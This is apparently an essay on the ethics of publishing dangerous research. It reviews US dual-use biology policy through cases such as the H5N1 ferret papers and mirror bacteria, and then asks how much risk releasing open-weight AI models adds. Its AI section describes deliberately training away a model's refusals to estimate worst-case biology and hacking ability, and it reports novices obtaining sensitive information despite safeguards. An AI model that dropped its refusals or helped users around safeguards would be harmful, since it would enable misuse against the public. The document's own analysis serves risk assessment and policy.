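Competition makes joint restraint difficult. Miller describes a firm that ought to drop a dangerous experiment but expects a less scrupulous rival to carry it out anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence that someone else would do the harm anyway in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that refusing would only give the job to someone else.

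Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he could not dismiss this as a mere excuse if the results really would be the same. But he distinguished it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he rejected with a story about a hundred bandits. On their first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each takes a single bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry.

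He also pointed to side effects that the defence leaves out. A scientist who takes the weapons job makes it easier for colleagues to do the same, while one who refuses publicly may persuade others to refuse.

Someone who publishes a dangerous method is often less replaceable than people claim. Suppose a rival is certain to publish the same method in two years, the method causes 500 expected deaths a year, and a vaccine already in development will end the danger in five years. Publishing now still adds 1,000 expected deaths, from the two extra years of danger.

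The defence that someone else would have done it anyway can also become true because people act on it. Michael Smithson, a psychologist who contributed to the same collection as Miller, imagines two countries that could each revive an extinct pathogen. Either would gain an advantage by doing so alone. If both do it, neither has an advantage, and an accidental release or a theft becomes more likely. Afterwards each government can truthfully say that the other would have gone ahead, although both would have been safer if neither had.

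A person can be to blame for a harm even when somebody else would certainly have done it. A hired killer who knows that his employer has a second killer waiting is still a murderer, although his refusal would not have saved the victim. Replaceability bears directly only on how much worse an act made the world, not on what the person did to the victim. A supplier is further from the death than a killer and so has less to answer for, but still bears some responsibility even if a rival would have supplied the killer instead. Bazargan-Forward's account does not cover such cases, because he confines it to harms that would not have happened without the supplier.

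A replaceable person has a better argument if their replacement would be worse. If someone runs a dangerous laboratory more safely than their likely successor would, they make a difference by staying in the job. That defence needs evidence about both people, and it fails if each candidate says the same about the other.

### Giving up control

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, argues that several parties can answer for the same harm, each for the choices it controlled. In his example, a fraudster who builds a site with Drupal answers for the fraud, while the project answers for how it handles security flaws. For open-weight AI, he would hold developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, hosting sites for the integrity of the files, companies that build products for the data and tools they connect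 to the model, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to alcohol regulation in American states, which set alcohol limits for drivers, license bars, and in many cases let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers can no longer monitor a model once they release its weights. If responsibility depends on control, it seems to pass to the users who download the model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) partly supports this view for hacking tools. It describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that everyone who contributes causally to a harm is responsible by default, but argues that toolmakers are less to blame when they could not foresee the harm or lacked the power to prevent it.

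The reply is that the developer gave up that power on purpose. The careless employee had no control over the bulldozer at midnight either, but that does not excuse him, because he could have taken the keys. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should make release decisions deliberately because access is permanent, and that they should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. Buytaert accepts much of this, writing that the release of a very dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. His comparison with Drupal also fails here, because honest site owners want to install Drupal's security fixes, but nobody misusing a model will install an update that stops them.

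Still, people often give up control without doing wrong. Authors cannot recall their books, and teachers cannot supervise their former pupils. A developer should not have to answer for every later use of a model, but it must justify the release itself, given what it could reasonably foresee at the time. That now includes the likelihood that some users will remove the safeguards. A company that keeps a model on its own servers stays responsible for longer, because it can still close an abuser's account after release.

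Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert would want clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting it to another country or website. The second condition is a version of the replaceability defence that legislators should take seriously, since a ban that stops nobody has drawbacks and no benefits. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally dangerous model can fairly use this defence to argue against a ban, but still has to justify publishing its own model.

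## What happened with dual-use research in biology

Buytaert would ask how much a release adds to the danger and whether blocking it would help. Biologists have argued over both questions since 2001. Four disputes over scientific papers led the United States to adopt successive sets of rules. These rules also matter abroad because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

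### Mousepox and poliovirus

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues reported that they had accidentally made mousepox deadlier. They had altered the virus to deliver a contraceptive vaccine to mice, which ruin crops in Australia, where the team worked. The altered virus instead killed mice that normally survive mousepox, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine.

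The researchers argued that other scientists needed to know about the danger, and that earlier papers had already pointed towards it. Critics replied that without the paper, an attacker would have had to pick this possibility out of thousands, which makes it what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The argument grew more heated that autumn, when someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians and killed five people. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* dates the alarm over dual-use research to the aftermath of those attacks and names the mousepox paper as one of two that caused it.

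In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group in New York State announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without using any natural virus. Wimmer presented the result partly as a warning that someone could bring polio back even after the world eradicated it, so governments should think hard before they stopped vaccinating. Critics, including the geneticist Craig Venter, called the work irresponsible, since virologists already expected it to work.

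After Wimmer's result, guarding virus samples was no longer enough, because a skilled laboratory could make at least a small virus from its published sequence. The obvious place to intervene is the supplier of made-to-order DNA, as Bostrom recommended. By November 2026 the US government had imposed new rules on such orders. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

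The poliovirus work also had a benefit that hardly anyone considered in 2002. Wimmer's laboratory later used its ability to build the virus to design weakened versions as candidate vaccines. Kitcher's "scientific faithful" have this kind of unplanned benefit in mind, though Wimmer's group could have designed the vaccines without announcing the synthesis as an achievement in itself.

In early 2003 the editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits, but they offered no method for estimating either.

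### Experiments of concern

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study dual-use research in biology. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that local committees should review in advance. The report left decisions about publication to scientists and journals and proposed a national board to advise them.

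Seumas Miller and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid added four kinds of experiment to the Fink list in a 2007 article, *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. Their additions cover work like Wimmer's, which fits the earlier list poorly because a synthetic copy of a virus is no more dangerous than the original.

The U.S. rule now in force, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has its own list of seven outcomes. Most of them were already in the Fink report, as Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now.

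| An experiment that... | Fink report (2004) | Miller and Selgelid (2007) | U.S. Government (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a vaccine ineffective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| makes a pathogen resist treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| makes a pathogen more harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| helps a pathogen spread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| changes which species it infects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| helps it escape detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
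| helps turn it into a weapon | Yes | Yes | Partly, if it becomes easier to disperse |
| makes a population more susceptible | No | No | Yes |
| revives a past pathogen | No | Yes | Yes |
| synthesises a pathogen | No | Yes | Only if it is eradicated or extinct |
| sequences a pathogen's genes | No | Yes | No |
| uses the smallpox virus | No | Yes | Only if it has a listed outcome |

Lists like these work best when scientists know what they will find. The mousepox team was not looking for a deadlier virus, so a reviewer who asked about its aims might well have approved the project. The 2026 policy requires researchers who unexpectedly reach a listed outcome to stop at once and report it within 24 hours, but by then they already have the knowledge.

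### The 1918 influenza virus

In 2005 a team led by Terrence Tumpey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that it had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The rebuilt virus was extremely lethal to mice. Another group published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence in the same week.

Before the papers appeared, officials referred them to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new body inspired by the Fink report. The board recommended publication, with an added explanation of the benefits to public health. Supporters argued that scientists had to learn what had made the virus so deadly to recognise another like it. The inventors Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, writing in the *New York Times*, called publication of the sequence "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of an atomic bomb.

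A virus, unlike a bomb, becomes less dangerous as more people become immune to it. After a related virus caused the 2009 pandemic, researchers found that the vaccine against it also protected mice from the 1918 virus. Millions of people have since had that vaccine or caught the 2009 virus, so an attacker would probably gain less from the 1918 sequence today than in 2005, though nobody could have guaranteed this when the board voted.

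### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

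*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that US officials asked the advisory board to review the drafts, although the board had no legal power to stop or change them. The board recommended that the journals publish the papers without "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research". In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the main authors of both papers, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

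In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The revised drafts made clear, among other things, that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. Some members also thought the details could help public health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. One member who disagreed, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce this result. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send the final paper abroad, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

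The board also changed its mind for a practical reason. Giving the details only to trusted researchers and health officials was a sensible compromise between suppression and full release, but nobody had a workable way to do it, as a WHO meeting in Geneva had also concluded in February. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's laboratories and health ministries to trust, and then keep hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. Such a system has to be in place before it is needed, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

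Supporters of publication expected health officials to compare bird viruses with the laboratory versions to see when a dangerous strain was emerging. Opponents feared that attackers would copy the work, or that more laboratories would take it up and one would have an accident. When H5N1 spread through American dairy cattle from 2024, scientists checked its genes for changes that help it adapt to mammals, so the knowledge has been useful. It is much harder to show that any government acted sooner because of the ferret experiments, since a wild virus could become dangerous through different changes. Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to the two papers.

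*From cases to capacity* argues that the bird flu debate left many questions open, including whether some lines of research should continue. It attributes this to the habit of treating each case as one scientist's ethical dilemma. The criticism is fair, because the viruses already existed by the time the board read the drafts, and the board could only decide how widely to share the method. The funding agency could have asked years earlier whether anyone should make the viruses.

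### From a funding pause to a ban

Epstein, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, notes that the United States had no general policy on such experiments when the dispute began. In March 2012 the government issued rules for dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The rules required funding agencies to review any project that used one of 15 pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce one of seven effects. The rules would have covered the bird flu work, but Epstein points out that they set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for research with much smaller dangers.

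A framework for H5N1 research followed in 2013, with stricter conditions. Under the most important one, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, scientists could make a more dangerous virus only if nature could produce it too. If nature could not, the research would protect people against a disease whose only likely source was an accident or theft at the laboratory.

By 2014, American government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild influenza sample with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. After these incidents, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively measured the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could measure its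 risks and benefits accurately, because its results are often unexpected. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it does not show that the benefits are larger than the risks.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. The pause lasted until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review framework in December 2017.

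The 2017 framework asked whether a project could reasonably be expected to produce a pathogen that would probably spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. It did not list specific pathogens. Some researchers objected that nobody knows what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that reviewers have to anticipate results, because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have begun.

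The framework also required that the benefits to society justify the risks, a condition close to Feinberg's test. Epstein points out that the benefits did not have to be specific or likely, so a vague hope of new knowledge might justify almost any risk. The "No Blue Sky" principle partly filled this gap by requiring that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic.

In seven years reviewers considered only four projects. They approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of another, and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff at American institutions, 63 of 361 respondents (about 17 percent) said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same place, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they did understand it, most of the research was escaping review. Epstein says the result is not reassuring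 in either case.

The COVID-19 pandemic turned this technical problem into a political one. NIH had funded work on altered bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where the pandemic began. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein thinks Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review. NIH has said that the viruses in that project were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source. Epstein found no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin.

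In May 2024 the US government combined its rules for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into a policy that took effect on 6 May 2025. Epstein criticises the new version for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days, which took more than fourteen months. In June 2025 NIH told grant holders that it would end its support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

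### The rules in December 2026

The policy of 20 July 2026 replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table, if the research could cause serious harm to society. Projects that might fall under the ban need a recommendation from an independent review body. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

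The ban depends on judgment more than its title suggests. Under a footnote, officials must weigh a project's contribution to medical treatments and vaccines against its possible harm, so the definition of what is forbidden depends partly on that weighing. The policy also excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. This avoids the absurdity of banning microbiology courses over a one-in-a-billion chance of harm. But it departs from Feinberg's rule that a graver harm should justify action at a lower probability, because the policy sets no lower threshold for outcomes that could kill millions.

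SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy and says it now bars both experiments like the bird flu ones and the revival of the 1918 virus.

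The policy counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund. Yet it permits scientists to design dangerous agents entirely on computers if no foreign entity of concern takes part. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the government will set up a group to monitor how AI is used in biology. That may be a reasonable first step, but an attacker could use the information in a design even if nobody has built it.

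The new system was still incomplete in early December 2026. The review body was due by 18 October. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance (until 17 November), and another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body both exist. In September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended research as paused, and no guidance lifting the suspension appears to have followed. Much of the research in the uncertain middle category is therefore on hold, including any that reviewers would eventually allow.

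The ban also applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must check all their research and report privately funded work of this kind, but companies that take no such funds are only encouraged to do the same. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists built with money from an American drug company. The government now provides less than half of life-science funding in the United States, so the ban leaves out much of the country's life-science research. Extending it to private research would require legislation or new regulations.

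### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise it, and that few natural enemies could keep it from spreading.

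The scientists who warned about mirror cells thought that making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells, and one, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her project. Scientists discussed the warning at further meetings in 2025, including one in Paris. Some chemists objected that the danger was speculative and that restrictions might spread to harmless work. The US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes it bars from federal funding.

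This is the strongest case so far for restriction in advance. The scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make the organism, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, but little was lost because no patient needed a mirror bacterium. Unlike Szilard in Bostrom's story, they could explain the danger openly, because nobody could build a mirror cell from a warning. A mirror cell is also very unlikely to arise naturally, so it fails the "No Blue Sky" test more clearly than any influenza virus.

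These advantages make the case a poor guide to others. Bird flu already existed and was killing people, and the scientists who altered it had a plausible medical purpose. People give up a distant goal more easily than a result they already have. Also, nobody has yet had to enforce the restraint against a laboratory that disagrees.

### How well people meet their duties

Journals, universities and funders are supposed to catch dangerous work that scientists miss. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (*Research Ethics*, 2026) argues that few of them do so reliably, and that today's dual-use research may therefore be unethical as a practice, even if nobody intends harm.

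The article describes a hypothetical virologist who takes annual training, consults colleagues, passes reviews by her university and funder, and submits her paper to a journal that checks for misuse. It contrasts her with evidence from earlier studies that few life scientists have training in biosafety and that junior researchers are often unaware they have any duties. Few journals have editors with relevant experience, few universities have a suitable committee, and only a few governments have policies. The experts also disagree about what they are looking for, and their estimates of the accident risk from the bird flu experiments differed by several orders of magnitude.

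The article reports no new survey, and its authors acknowledge that research on the subject is scarce. Some of their evidence is other scholars' proposals for reform, which show that those scholars think the system is inadequate but not how often it fails. They also compare oversight to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another, but then argue that a single failure can undermine the whole system. But layers are useful because the others can still work when one fails. A greater worry is that they may fail together, since a scientist who has never heard of dual use will not alert a committee that has never reviewed dual-use research.

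Epstein's figures are better evidence, because they compare the four projects that reached reviewers with the dozens of institutions that may have been doing such work. Other sources suggest that practice is changing slowly. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that publishers told the organization in September 2025 about checks such as author declarations. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes standard questions on application forms, with more scrutiny for more dangerous projects. That would take little effort and would at least make every applicant think about misuse once.

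### Twenty-five years without a known attack

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the mousepox, poliovirus, 1918 flu or bird flu papers. Defenders of publication can fairly say that the worst predictions have not come true, but the record is much too short to show that publishing was safe.

By the end of 2026 the five main papers had been available for a combined total of about 98 years. If each paper had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be about 91 percent. At 1 in 100 per year, it would be about 37 percent. A record of no attacks is strong evidence only against chances above roughly 3 in 100 per year, and few critics claimed the danger was that high. If an attack would kill a million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year means 1,000 expected deaths per paper each year.

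The chance of an attack based on these papers may also be rising, because they stay in print while DNA synthesis becomes cheaper and more people learn the skills. The first 25 years may therefore be the safest. Investigators might also fail to connect an attack with a paper that the attacker had read years earlier. On the other hand, the lack of known attacks based on these papers fits the view that skill matters more than information. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had both the material and the training, though he died before any trial and some experts doubt the finding.

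The promised benefits are also hard to verify. There is no known case of the bird flu papers preventing a pandemic, but such a case would be as hard to detect as an attack that never happened. The vaccine work that followed the poliovirus synthesis is a more concrete benefit, but it came from being able to build the virus, not from publicizing that it could be built.

The evidence of harm is clearer for accidents. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared two decades earlier came back and killed perhaps 700,000 people. Its genes had barely changed in the meantime, so most scientists who have studied it think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The outbreak involved no attacker or published method, so censoring journals would not have prevented those deaths.

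## How much danger does releasing an AI model add?

The American advisory board that read the bird flu papers had to guess how much they would help an attacker. Researchers can partly measure how much an AI model would help by comparing its scores with those of other models, training away its safeguards to see what it will then do, and giving it to volunteers with no expertise. These tests give some evidence of what a release would change, but they do not show how likely an attack is.

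### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models, texts and tools already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made it the standard test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who thinks open models are dangerous to name the threat, describe how common it already is and how well society defends against it, and show what open models add. They also asked for a judgment of how hard it would be to defend against the added danger, and a statement of what remains uncertain. They concluded that the research published by then was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse.

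Suppose that 10 in 10,000 would-be attackers could succeed with a search engine alone, 28 with the best model they can already download, and 30 with a new one. Attackers would succeed three times as often with the new model as with a search engine alone, but releasing it would add only 2 successes per 10,000 attackers. They could already achieve the other 18 with a public model.

Developers set this danger against the benefits of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Small organisations can adapt an open model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, outside researchers can search it for faults, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Users also don't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw a model they depend on.

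The benefits of releasing a model should also be measured against what existing models already provide. If a nearly identical model is available, a new one adds little danger, but it also gives a hospital or a translator little that they could not already get. A developer who counts only the added danger, but counts the benefits as if no other model existed, will nearly always decide to release.

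### Attackers and defenders

A release strengthens defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that which side gains more from published AI research depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether anyone will work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how fast it can reach everyone who needs it.

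Disclosing software flaws does fairly well by these standards, because a company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Many computer scientists learned from such flaws that disclosure usually helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned them not to assume the same of AI research. For example, if a program can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices.

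The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders can therefore differ between two skills of the same model. Its ability to find software flaws might help defenders more, while its knowledge of virology might help attackers more, because vaccines take so long to make. A developer who publishes the weights releases both skills at once.

Even in computer security, the advantage may have shifted to attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) observes that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard every possible entry point. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

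### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The published models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can train the refusals away, so testing only the published version would have shown little about the danger. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before release. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats or greatly increases the danger of cyberattacks. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

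*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied the danger of releasing a model. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

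OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below High in biology. The hostile version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. SecureBio, an outside group, found that it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. It was significantly better than other open models at spotting what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, but on most tests at least one of them already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing it.

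Extra training hardly improved the hacking version. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve three quarters of them. That many failed attempts might not matter to someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably alert the owners of a live system.

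The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not put those models through the same hostile training. The comparison with o3 tends to understate it. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a clever attacker might get out of the model, but a real attacker would also have to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and could lose the account. An open model with the same score is therefore more useful to a criminal than a closed one.

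OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, although it published its methods and used an outside tester. Its results apply only to a model from 2025, and open models have become much better at hacking since then.

### What novices can do with a model

Test scores measure what a model knows, but an attacker also has to put that knowledge to use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models beat its expert baseline by up to 60 percent on some biology and chemistry questions. These scores don't show whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work, which researchers can learn only by testing untrained people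 in a laboratory.

The largest such trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for misuse. For eight weeks each person worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials they needed.

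Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers therefore pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, and finished growing cells about six days earlier.

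The low success rates may be partly because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, but some of the models' advice was also wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reread the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found many errors, including wrong choices of materials. Newer models make fewer of these errors, so the trial probably understates how much a novice could get from AI today. The trial used closed models, but by early 2026 leading open models were less than a year behind closed ones, so people can now probably download a model at least as good as those the participants used.

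AI helped much more with work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had expert scores for four sets of problems, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of them. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. About 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

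The two trials are reasonably consistent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Results from studies that test only planning fall somewhere in between. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares results since 2023. Its table shows no significant help in Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts, but a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 a year later.

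The probabilities of the steps behind an attack multiply, so a model that makes only the necessary skill 1.4 times as likely also makes an attack 1.4 times as likely. That may be a small increase for a rare event, but it is worth preventing when a million people could die. More importantly, the figure can change. Laboratory work is the main remaining barrier, and the 2025 trial shows only that the models of that summer did not remove it.

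### How far open models lag at hacking

The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with abilities that only closed models have today. In July 2026, AISI measured this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face's engineers used that month, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

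AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

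The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these scores do not show that the models could break into a well-protected company. The institute also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps of two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, give that warning some support. AISI and its American counterpart found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

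Moonshot tried to limit the danger in the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October and released as open weights on 4 November. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that a user cannot switch off. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kind of filtering resisted hostile retraining ten times as well as defences added afterwards. But its effect depends on what the developer removes and on whether the dangerous skill can be separated from useful ones. OpenAI had halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained on all of it. Hacking may be even harder to separate, because a model that is very good at writing and repairing software already has most of the skills needed to break it.

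### Commey's model of who gains from a release

Lag times show when an ability becomes public, but not who gains from it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company decides whether to withhold a dual-use AI model. If it does, others look for substitutes by stealing a copy, buying access through intermediaries, developing their own model or waiting for a foreign release. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, usually find a substitute sooner than defenders, many of whom are small organisations with little money.

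Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives it to everyone, so what release adds for a group at time *t* is

added capability = q × e^(−λt),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's main example uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1), the figures after one year are these:

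| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | No other route | About 0 | Nearly 1 |

Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it. Release gives them nearly all of the model's capability, because they had no other way to obtain it. Withholding a model therefore hinders careless criminals a good deal but determined states only a little, which is almost the reverse of how people usually defend withholding.

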